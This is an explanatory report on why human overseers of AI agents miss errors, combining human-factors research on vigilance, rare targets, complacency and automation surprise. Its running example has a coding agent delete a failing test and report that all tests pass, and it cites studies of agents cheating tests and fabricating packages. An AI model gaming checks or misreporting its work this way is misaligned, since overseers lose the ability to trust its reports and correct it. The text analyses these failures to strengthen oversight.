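# Why human overseers miss or misread unexpected AI behavior

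## What an overseer does and where oversight can fail

Human oversight of AI agents means making a person responsible for noticing and correcting an AI system's wrong actions. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. The overseer is often simply the agent's user, and sometimes an employee assigned to watch it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when it creates a risk, and measures its effectiveness by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. By that measure, a person's presence is not effective oversight unless it reduces harm. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, but the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to a decision process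 does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined for decades why pilots, plant operators and hospital staff miss the errors they are there to find. Research on people who oversee AI agents is much newer, and much of it is still conceptual.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

An overseer mostly knows an agent's work through its trace, the record of its steps, tool calls and stated reasons. The oversight setup determines how much of the trace the overseer sees and when.

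Under step-by-step approval, the agent pauses before an action and displays a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve or refuse that action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent by default asked users for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. An overseer who watches a running agent sees its steps as they happen and can interrupt, but the agent does not wait for approval. A reviewer of finished work sees the result, and as much of the trace as they choose to open, after the agent has acted.

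A monitor, an automated system that reads an agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them, can do part of the overseer's job. By August 2026, a monitor had replaced step-by-step approval as the default in Claude Code. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes it as a classifier that evaluates each action and blocks those that look harmful.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the term "human in the loop" covers several different safeguards, which vary in the information the overseer has, the delay and the workload. For example, a user who approves only a general plan cannot catch a wrong value in a command that later carries it out, while a user who approves each command may catch that value but not notice that the commands together lead to an undesirable result.

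*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews, held in the summer of 2025, with 17 experienced software developers who could choose how to oversee their agents. Before a run, the developers put effort into writing standing instructions and drafting plans with the agent. They rarely watched it work, and they talked mostly about reviewing the results afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large technology company. The developers also tended to hand over small tasks, which need less watching, so the pattern may not hold for runs of several hours. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often.

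### Five links and a deleted test

Under any arrangement, oversight works only if five things happen in order: evidence of a wrong action is visible, and the overseer looks at it, recognises it as abnormal, interprets it correctly, and acts in time. Gaube and colleagues give a similar list, in which information must be available and the overseer must detect it, interpret it, be able to intervene, and have a feasible intervention. Their "detection" covers both looking and recognising. Separating the two is useful because a person can skip a file, or read it and see nothing odd, and these failures need different remedies.

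Suppose an online shop's software has 214 tests, small programs that check whether it behaves as it should. One test checks that a customer cannot use the same discount code twice, and it fails because the software allows this. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the failing test. The agent tries two changes without success, deletes the test, runs the other 213 and reports that all tests pass. The report is true, but customers can still use a discount code twice.

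**The evidence is shown.** The deletion appears in the trace and in the diff, which shows the lines the agent added and removed. If the developer's screen shows only the closing message, she can't catch the deletion, however carefully she reads. A permission prompt might not reveal it either if the agent deleted the file from within a longer script and the prompt gave only the script's name.

**The overseer looks at it.** Suppose the diff is one click away and covers eleven files. The developer opens the files that contain the shop's own code but skips the test files because the tests have passed. This shortcut is common. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and one said that test results were easier to review than the code.

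**She recognises it as abnormal.** If she opens the test file, she finds a block of removed lines. Whether she finds this unusual depends on what she expects. Agents also delete obsolete tests, and a developer who has seen ten such removals has little reason to question the eleventh. She could also notice the deletion from the figure of 213, but only if she remembers that it used to be 214.

**She must interpret the missing test correctly.** Once she notices that the test is gone, she may wrongly decide that it was a duplicate, particularly if the agent said it was tidying up. Or she may suspect sabotage, when the trace shows only that the agent satisfied its instruction literally. The correct interpretation is that the bug is still there and that "all tests pass" is no longer evidence of whether it has been fixed.

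The overseer has to reject the change before it reaches customers. If the company releases new code automatically within minutes, she can fully understand the change and still be too late to stop it. If another team controls releases, she has to find someone with the authority to stop the release.

The losses compound across the five links. If each link holds in 90 percent of the cases where the earlier ones have held, the developer stops about 59 percent of such deletions, even though nobody has been especially careless. A perfect display would fix only the first link, raising the figure to about 66 percent.

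The behaviour in the example does occur in practice. It is usually called reward hacking, which means that the agent passes the check without doing the task. In *Persistent Prompting* (2025), the software engineer Kent Beck lists "never delete tests" among the instructions he is tired of repeating to his coding agent. *Agentic coding and agentic software testing go together* describes an agent that altered test code to make the tests easier to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) provoked such conduct on purpose by giving models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so that a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, the strongest model in that trial, cheated in 54 percent of one set of tasks. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents replaced missing software packages with stand-ins they had made themselves, after which the tests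 passed. An explicit instruction against this made it less frequent but did not end it, though the samples were small.

### Catches, misses and false alarms

So far the agent has been in the wrong, but an overseer does not know in advance whether it is. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore treats oversight as a signal detection task, like a radar operator's job of telling aircraft from noise. Such a task has four possible outcomes.

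| | The overseer objects | The overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **The action was wrong** | Catch: she restores the discount test | Miss: the discount test stays deleted |
| **The action was acceptable** | False alarm: she restores a test for a feature that the shop has dropped | Correct acceptance: the obsolete test stays deleted |

The bottom row matters because "unexpected" does not mean "harmful". An unexpected action is one that the overseer did not foresee, and it may be harmful, harmless or even right. Slides on automation from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, count among automation failures the case in which a system "fails to perform as the human expects" because the human has a wrong idea of what it is doing. There the thing that needs correcting may be the idea. (The reverse also happens. A deleted test would hardly surprise Beck, and it would still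 be wrong.)

Experts raise false alarms too. The physicists who built *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a set of research calculations for testing AI agents, at first marked several answers by the model Astra as errors. When they looked more closely, they found subtle mistakes in their own reference solutions, and after they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. An overseer with less time to check might well have overruled the correct answer and recorded it as an error caught.

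How often an overseer catches bad actions and how often they object to acceptable ones depend on two separate things: how well they can tell good actions from bad, and how willing they are to object. If an agent deletes 20 tests, ten of which it should have left alone, a trusting developer might object to six of the wrong deletions and one of the acceptable ones. A suspicious colleague might object to nine of the wrong deletions and four of the acceptable ones. Both judge 15 of the 20 correctly. They can tell good from bad equally well, and differ only in how much evidence they want before they object. A third developer who objects to nine of the wrong deletions and only one of the acceptable ones is better at telling them apart, perhaps because she looks up what each test was for.

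A single accuracy figure hides this difference, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes the usual evaluations of AI-assisted decisions for this reason. The remedies also differ. Better information or more expertise can improve people's ability to discriminate. Urging them to be more careful may only make them more willing to object, so they catch more problems but also raise more false alarms. Sometimes that is worthwhile. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best threshold depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome. A false alarm over a deleted test takes up a few minutes, while a miss may cost the shop money for months. The best threshold also depends on who is more often right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people taking advice from an AI rather than overseeing an agent. In its model, a readiness to accept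 the advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the human and can hurt them when the human is more accurate.

A high approval rate does not by itself show whether overseers are paying attention. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic suspects that users click reflexively, but an attentive overseer would approve about as often if the agent seldom erred.

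### Situation awareness

An overseer needs a correct picture of what is going on to object for the right reason. Human factors researchers call this situation awareness. The most widely cited account comes from Mica Endsley, who first formally defined the term in 1988 and distinguishes three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. In the shop example, the developer perceives that a test file is gone, understands that the bug is still there, and projects that customers will keep using discount codes twice and that the next faulty change to that part of the software will also go unnoticed.

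Which of these levels an overseer needs depends on the arrangement. A reviewer of finished work mostly needs only to perceive and understand, because the action has already happened. Someone who answers a permission prompt has to project the consequences, because the action has not happened yet and the prompt shows only the command.

Critics have called the concept of situation awareness circular because an investigator infers from a bad response that the operator had lost it, and then explains the response by that loss. The criticism is fair when nobody has measured awareness separately, but some researchers have done so. The slides from the National Academies summarise a 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li, which found that people had less situation awareness the more of a task the automation had taken over, even while it was working well. The analysis predates today's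 agents, so it is reasonable to expect the same effect with them, but the analysis did not test this.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the most influential paper in this field, examines why taking work away from people would leave them worse at supervising it. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and so automate whatever they can, leaving the operator with the tasks they could not think how to automate. In practice, these are monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

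People are bad at monitoring, and Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. So the plant needs an automatic alarm, and someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse problem is that the plant has an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator. If the system weighs more factors, and does so faster, no operator can check its decisions in real time, only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge considered the monitor's task impossible where human judgement was not good enough to make the decision in the first place.

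Operators rarely have to take over, so they get little practice and their skills fade. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A monitor who has to step in at once must decide with minimal information, when something has already gone wrong and the work requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

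She also noticed that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, and she recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. The agent in the online shop instead disconnected the alarm and reported the absence of alerts as success.

Later papers suggest that the 1983 argument about plants also applies to AI. Baxter and colleagues found in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012) that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Endsley came to a similar view of AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) and added five new ironies, including the difficulty of understanding such systems at all. Both papers are reviews and arguments, and neither measures how people oversee agents. The settings also differ. A developer can usually stop a coding agent and think for an hour, which nobody can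 do with an aircraft in flight. But monitoring was the plant operator's job, while the user of an agent has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) emphasises.

Developers who use AI agents can similarly lack a picture of the current state. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a very small change, something like a font size, to a program an agent had written took quite a while because the developer first had to work out how the program was put together.

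## Why rare errors go unseen: attention and expectation

Even a careful, skilled overseer can miss an error in plain view. She may have watched for too long, errors may be so rare that she no longer expects one, or the agent may have worked so well that she has turned to something else. All three apply to the developer in the online shop after two hours of apparently faultless work by an agent, so nobody could tell from the miss alone what caused it. Experimenters can separate the causes by changing one and holding the others constant.

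### Decline over a watch

The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying watchkeeping at the request of the Royal Air Force and published his first results in 1948. In his Clock Test, a stand-in for a radar display, participants watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from this work. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such research, Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

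Researchers still dispute whether people become less able to tell a double jump from a single one (lower sensitivity, written d′) or less willing to report one (a stricter criterion). In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies by See and colleagues found lost sensitivity in a wide variety of tasks. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in many modern experiments raise almost no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can hardly fall further. Growing reluctance to report then shows up only as fewer detections, which looks the same as lost sensitivity.

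A simpler possibility is that people stop paying attention for a while. McCarley and Yamani found evidence in 2021 for all of these changes together. When other researchers applied the same method to a larger dataset, they found evidence for lapses, in which a person fails to respond at all, rather than for lost sensitivity.

People may grow more reluctant to report targets during a session because they start out expecting more than there are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. If he was right, part of what looks like tiredness is people learning how rare the targets are.

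How long evidence stays visible matters when people oversee agents. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal remains in view. The lines of a live trace scroll away, while a diff stays on the screen until the developer closes it, so the decline should affect someone who watches a running agent more than someone who reviews finished work. This is an inference, because the experiments used clock hands, flashes and tones.

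### The effect of rarity

People can miss rare things even when the image stays in view. Radiologists and airport screeners can look at each image until they choose to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, but what they are looking for may be rare. Breast screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women. In a 2005 laboratory study, the vision researchers Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often a target appeared and found that people missed a far larger share of targets when targets were rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect.

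Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20 percent of the threats when 20 appeared in 40 bags, and about 40 percent when the same kinds of threat appeared 20 times in 1,000 bags. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports a similar effect in simulated camera surveillance. Participants missed about 45 percent of threats when two occurred in two hours and 25 percent when 25 occurred in the same time. Most of the missed events were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

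Studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found the effect even in experts such as trained radiologists and airport security officers. The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised the number of false alarms. Seeded errors are based on the same idea.

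When targets are rare, people usually report a smaller share of them and raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they need stronger evidence before reporting one. They also stop searching sooner. Eye-tracking studies show that people often never look directly at a rare target and are more likely to dismiss it when they do. An overseer could likewise fail to look at a rare error, or look at it and fail to recognise it. Some misses in the laboratory come from answering too quickly, and people catch these if they can correct their last answer.

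Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most of the effect of rarity to mind wandering. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for one group and 50 percent for the other, and after one in four displays the program asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. The researchers still think rarity has some direct effect, because the rival statistical models fitted almost equally well. The experiment also manipulated rarity but not mind wandering, so something else, such as boredom, could cause both the wandering and the misses. If their account is right, rarity and lapses of attention are less separate than the older experiments implied, and telling an overseer to lower her threshold will not help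 much while her mind is wandering.

In some experiments, people widen a category as its examples become rare and start to count borderline cases they would earlier have passed over, so rarity does not always make people stricter. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, examines whether feedback determines if people narrow or widen the category. An overseer rarely gets feedback on the errors she misses, so it is hard to predict whether she will come to flag more ambiguous actions or fewer.

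### How many misses are optimal

A stricter criterion may be the right response to rarity. Signal detection theory gives the threshold that an ideal observer would use:

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the base rate, the share of actions that are wrong. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is than a correct acceptance, and the cost of a miss is how much worse it is than a catch. β is the strength of evidence the overseer should demand before objecting. If β is 5, she should object only when what she sees is at least five times as likely to come from a wrong action as from an acceptable one. The formula comes from comparing expected losses. Before she weighs the evidence, the expected loss from accepting is p times the cost of a miss, and the expected loss from objecting is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. She should object when the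 evidence makes the first loss at least as large as the second.

To turn β into a miss rate, suppose the overseer rates how suspicious each action seems on a scale. Acceptable actions average 0 and wrong ones average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages, so d′ = 2. If both distributions are normal, the best cut-off is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

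If half the actions are wrong and the two kinds of mistake cost the same, β is 1 and the cut-off is 1. She misses the wrong actions that fall below it, about 16 percent of them. If only 1 percent are wrong, β is 99, the cut-off moves up to 1 + 4.6/2, or about 3.3, and she misses about 90 percent. She can still tell good actions from bad equally well and is still making the best decisions available to her, so the extra misses are due only to wrong actions being rarer.

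The threshold moves back down when misses are more harmful. The table shows the formula's results for 10,000 actions, 100 of them wrong, with d′ still at 2.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Share of errors missed | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 56% | 44 | 158 |
| 100 | 16% | 84 | about 1,580 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 98 | about 5,560 |

In the top row, the ideal overseer objects about 15 times in 10,000 and makes 95 mistakes, compared with 100 for someone who approved everything without reading it. In the bottom row, the overseer rejects more than half of all acceptable work, which makes the agent nearly useless. Only a higher d′ can reduce both misses and false alarms.

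People do not follow the formula closely. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them faster and more accurately, but when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. An overseer also has to guess the base rate. If she assumes the ten errors she caught were the only ones, she will estimate the rate at 0.1 percent. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold for that rate would catch fewer than one error in 100.

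### Complacency after steady performance

The formula assumes that the overseer looks at every action. She may skip some if she is complacent, meaning that she checks the system less than its error rate and the stakes call for.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant-reliability automation caught substantially fewer of its failures than those with variable-reliability automation.

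Rarity does not explain this well, since the constant condition included people whose automation failed often. Its reliability stayed the same, and nothing prompted them to look again. People could still see failures. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. The problem arose when steering and fuel also needed their attention. Users of agents are in much the same position because they have their own work to do.

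People may expect automation to be reliable because of its reputation, before they have any experience with it. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) studied what people do in simulated air traffic control when they have been led to expect a certain reliability but have not experienced it, and the automation then fails once. A developer may likewise have read an agent's impressive test scores before she has seen it do anything. The 1993 experiment tested only reliability that people had experienced, so it does not show how a good reputation alone affects them.

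### Where people look

The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens developed a model of how people divide their attention between several places, with pilots scanning their instruments as the main case. Its name, SEEV, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form it is a sum:

Chance of looking at a place = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Researchers weight each term to fit the setting. Salience is how strongly something catches the eye, and effort is how much work it takes to look there. Expectancy is how often new information appears there, and value is how much that information matters to the person's tasks. An ideal observer would decide where to look using only expectancy and value.

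Suppose the developer now has three agents running. One rewrites product descriptions and prints a new line every few seconds. Another tidies image files and keeps stopping to ask for permission in a flashing box. The third is changing the code that takes payments and works silently in a window behind the other two.

The flashing box is the most salient, although a mistake with an image file would do little harm. The product descriptions have the highest expectancy, because there is always something new to read. Checking on the payment agent takes effort, because she has to find its window and remember what she asked it to do. Its window seldom changes, so expectancy is low, and nothing will flash if the agent deletes a test. Only value draws her there, and it has to outweigh all the other factors.

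Expectancy also helps to explain complacency. Each time an overseer looks and finds nothing new, she has less reason to expect something next time, so she checks steady automation less often. Researchers have compared this model of attention with the eye movements of pilots and drivers, but applying it to the oversight of AI agents is an extrapolation. It is still useful for working out why an overseer keeps looking in the wrong place, since the remedy for low salience is a better alert, while the remedy for high effort is fewer windows.

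### Fatigue from checking AI work

The older experiments mostly involved watching for simple signals. Checking what an AI system has written takes more thought, and researchers have begun to measure the burden this places on people.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Help Hurts*, asked 60 participants to work on three Python programming tasks. They compared working without AI with using three interfaces to the same language model: suggestions within the code, a chat window and a structured request form. With AI, participants reported less workload, finished sooner and wrote more correct programs. The researchers also built an index of "verification load" from behaviour such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switches between windows. Stress and fatigue rose over the tasks, and the index statistically accounted for part of the rise. So the same tool could make a task easier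 and still leave people more tired from checking its output. However, the tasks were small, most of the data came from a single session, and the assistants, unlike agents, could not use tools or read a larger body of code.

Other measurements conflict on whether AI help raises mental load, perhaps because they cover different work. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people read code to understand it while also responding to a second signal. People with AI help responded more slowly, a sign that the main task took up more of their capacity. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) examined people writing code and found that two of ten physiological measures differed with AI help. Both pointed to a lower load, though the effect on brain activity was small. AI may well save effort in writing code but add some in reading, which is most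 of what overseers do.

Reported workload also depends on the setting. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), developers reported less workload in controlled sessions when they used either chat or in-code suggestions, but in their everyday work they rated tasks with AI as more demanding than tasks without it. They may have turned to AI for the harder tasks.

Responsibility adds to the strain. An engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reported having to work harder with AI and read the results line by line because of being accountable for them. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers over several months. Some described a growing burden of checking, but others said they had become less cautious. One recalled doing a lot more fact-checking six months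 earlier. That could be complacency, or it could be sensible if the tools had improved.

Surveys suggest that this strain also affects workers outside programming. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* discusses a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers that linked mental fatigue from overseeing AI to more errors and to intentions to quit. Most of this evidence concerns how hard people work and how they feel. It suggests that tired overseers are more likely to miss errors, but a direct test would put known errors into an agent's trace and compare the number caught by fresh overseers with the number caught by tired ones.

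### When looking less is rational

An overseer who checks a reliable agent less often may be using her time well, so a low catch rate does not prove complacency. To show complacency, one first has to work out how much checking is worth doing.

A look is worth its cost when

p × c × L > k

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that looking will catch the error in time, L is the loss this prevents, and k is the cost of looking. Suppose that 1 percent of an agent's changes are wrong, that a look catches 80 percent of these, and that a missed error costs the shop $500. A look is then worth $4 on average. If it takes three minutes and costs $3 of the developer's time, she should look every time. If only 0.1 percent of changes are wrong, the look is worth 40 cents and she should skip most of them. But if the rare error would cost $50,000, perhaps because the agent is working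 on the payment code, the look is worth $40 and skipping it is a mistake, however reliable the agent has been. The objection therefore holds for cheap errors and fails for expensive ones.

It also assumes that she knows the error rate. A run of successes is weaker evidence of a low rate than it feels. After 300 faultless changes, an error rate of 1 percent is still just about plausible, since an agent with that rate would make no mistakes in 300 changes about 5 percent of the time. To bring the plausible rate down to 0.1 percent, she would need about 3,000 faultless changes. These estimates hold only if the conditions stay the same, and a new version of the agent or a new kind of task can change them without her noticing. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that 20 people who watched a simulated robot sort objects into two bins were poor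 at detecting changes in its accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that people do not make the best use of even a good aid. In the detection task of *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), people made nearly optimal use of an aid that was close to guessing, but fell far short of the optimum with a highly reliable one. This means they wasted more of the better aid's potential benefit, not necessarily that they performed worse with it.

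The other condition is that the safeguards fail independently. If 1 percent of the agent's changes are wrong, and the shop's tests catch 90 percent of those whatever the agent does, only about 0.1 percent of the changes that reach the developer are wrong, and with ordinary stakes she can safely check less. But if the agent gets wrong changes past the tests by altering or deleting the tests, the rate stays at 1 percent while she is checking less because she relies on them, so both safeguards fail together. A study of simulated air traffic control, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), similarly suggests that adding a simpler aid to a more advanced one could help people if the simpler aid stayed reliable when the advanced one failed, but could harm them if it failed too.

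Errors can also depend on one another. An agent that has misunderstood how discounts work may repeat the mistake in 200 files, so the shop faces one large loss instead of the few small ones expected from the average. A company that could not survive the large loss should pay for more checking than the formula indicates. Early checks are especially valuable when errors are linked, because catching the mistake in one of the first files could prevent the other 199 errors.

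An overseer who looks less also learns less about the error rate, a drawback the formula leaves out. If she stops looking altogether, the agent will seem faultless to her whether it is or not. Checking a small random share of its work, including work that looks routine, would keep her estimate unbiased with far less effort than checking everything.

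## Automation surprise: not knowing what the agent is set to do

An overseer can look in the right place and still misread what she sees because she is wrong about what the system is set to do. Aviation researchers call it an automation surprise when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or does nothing when the operator expected it to act. Many of these surprises involve modes, which are settings or internal states that change what a system does with the same input. In one airliner, for example, pilots enter both the rate and the angle of descent on the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute looks much like 2.5 degrees, and the active mode determines which one the aircraft follows. Mode errors were common enough that the ATA, an association of US airlines, called for near-term action to prevent them (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). Mode awareness means knowing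 which mode a system is in and what it will do in that mode.

### What pilots knew about their automation

Much of the early evidence comes from Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots of airliners with computer screens in place of most dials. The flight management system in these aircraft can follow a programmed route from just after takeoff to landing. In an experiment they published in 1994, 20 airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737 trainer. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in such cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training to fly with them.

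The pilots had few problems with routine tasks such as changing the route, but many in unusual situations. Before takeoff, the experimenters asked each of the 20 pilots how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward to takeoff power, so a pilot who pulls them back without disconnecting it will see them advance again. Sixteen pilots described pulling the throttles back but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. One of the four who did mention it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it was for. Only five pilots could name both mode labels that should appear during the takeoff run. Pilots also have to get out of the automatic approach mode if a controller orders a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to do this, and seven knew none.

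The experimenters also cut off the glideslope signal, a radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The symbols that depended on it vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

The takeoff result came from asking pilots to describe the procedure, and a pilot who feels the throttles move might react better. Still, the pilots were missing more than a few facts. Many did not know where the gaps in their knowledge were, because a handful of familiar modes had been enough for ordinary flights. Some said afterwards that they had never thought about the situation.

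In 1995 Sarter and Woods argued that the usual idea of a mode error, taking an action that would be right in a different mode, no longer covered the problem. A simple word processor changes mode only when its user presses something. A flight management system also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits, so the pilot's error may be a failure to act.

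Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings developed this into a general account of automation surprise in a 1997 chapter, which *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarizes. A surprise starts when the crew is wrong about what the automation is set to do. Crews usually discover the error from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays, for example when it flies past the point where it should have started to descend. By then they may have little time to recover. The risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A coding agent that works for an hour in a hidden window easily meets all three conditions.

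The remedy depends on why the overseer does not know what the agent is set to do. Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* distinguishes pilots who misunderstand how the automation works from pilots who understand it but lack current information about its state. Pilots do not need to know the engineering, but they do need to know where the system gets its information, what it controls and what targets it is trying to reach. The developer in the online shop knew what her agent could read and which commands it could run, but she was wrong about its target. She wanted the discount code repaired, while the agent was working towards a test report without failures.

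### Changes that nobody ordered

Asking pilots about modes doesn't show where they look. In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded both where pilots looked and what they knew about the automation. According to *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles. An eye tracker recorded what they looked at, and after the flight they took a test on how the automation works.

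In *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary report how often the pilots failed to look at the mode display within 20 seconds of a change.

| How the mode changed | Pilots did not look within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot changed it | 34% |
| It changed by itself, as the pilot could expect | 31% |
| It changed by itself and was less expected | 40% |

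Operators may find it harder to notice changes they did not command, but whether they expect a change seems to matter more than who commanded it. Someone who presses a button knows that there is something to check, and when. When the system changes its own mode, the only sign may be a new label with a green box around it for ten seconds. A pilot who is busy elsewhere has to foresee the change to look in time, and that takes a good understanding of the system. But the measured difference, 34 versus 40 percent, is small, and pilots missed expected automatic changes no more often than changes they had made themselves. The importance of expectation also fits Wickens's model of attention, in which expectancy plays a part.

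People can even report what they expect a display to show without looking at it. In a 2006 study by Björklund and colleagues, also described by Mumaw and colleagues, six crews flew a simulated Boeing 737 under a rule to look at each mode change and then call it out. For 40 percent of the changes, they did not look within 20 seconds. They called out 146 changes but had looked at the display first for only 32 of them. For the other 114, they were presumably announcing what they expected it to show.

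Looking at the display did not prevent mode errors either. During cruise in the 2007 study, the 747 was in a mode that would not start the descent automatically. Four of the 20 pilots corrected this. Mumaw and Billman recount in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that nine of the other 16 looked at the label and did nothing, and that many pilots were then surprised when the aircraft stayed level. The experimenters also displayed a false label three times in each flight, naming the wrong mode for that phase. Pilots looked at a false label in 31 cases and said it was wrong in one. Some may not have taken the label in, and others may have read it without knowing it was wrong. Eye tracking cannot distinguish between these, so it would also be a poor test of whether a developer has understood the word "auto" at the bottom of her screen.

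### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

A mode change can go unnoticed for more than a day, even by people who check their position every hour. On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, carrying about 1,500 people, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Nobody was hurt. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the error to the previous day, shortly after the ship left Bermuda for Boston.

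Within about an hour of departure, the cable between the ship's GPS antenna and its receiver came apart. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, calculating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. Dead reckoning does not account for wind and current, which were slowly pushing the ship sideways. The receiver gave a brief alarm, and after that the only sign of the change on its display was a few small letters, including "DR". The coordinates looked as precise as before. The autopilot could not detect that they were no longer satellite positions and kept steering by them.

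The bridge had safeguards, but most of them depended on the same information. The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning and would have sounded an alarm if the two had drifted apart. But the GPS receiver was now doing dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed readings, so the two agreed. The officers plotted the GPS position every hour and always found it on the planned route, because the autopilot was steering to keep it there. As with the shop's 213 passing tests, passing these checks was no longer evidence that all was well.

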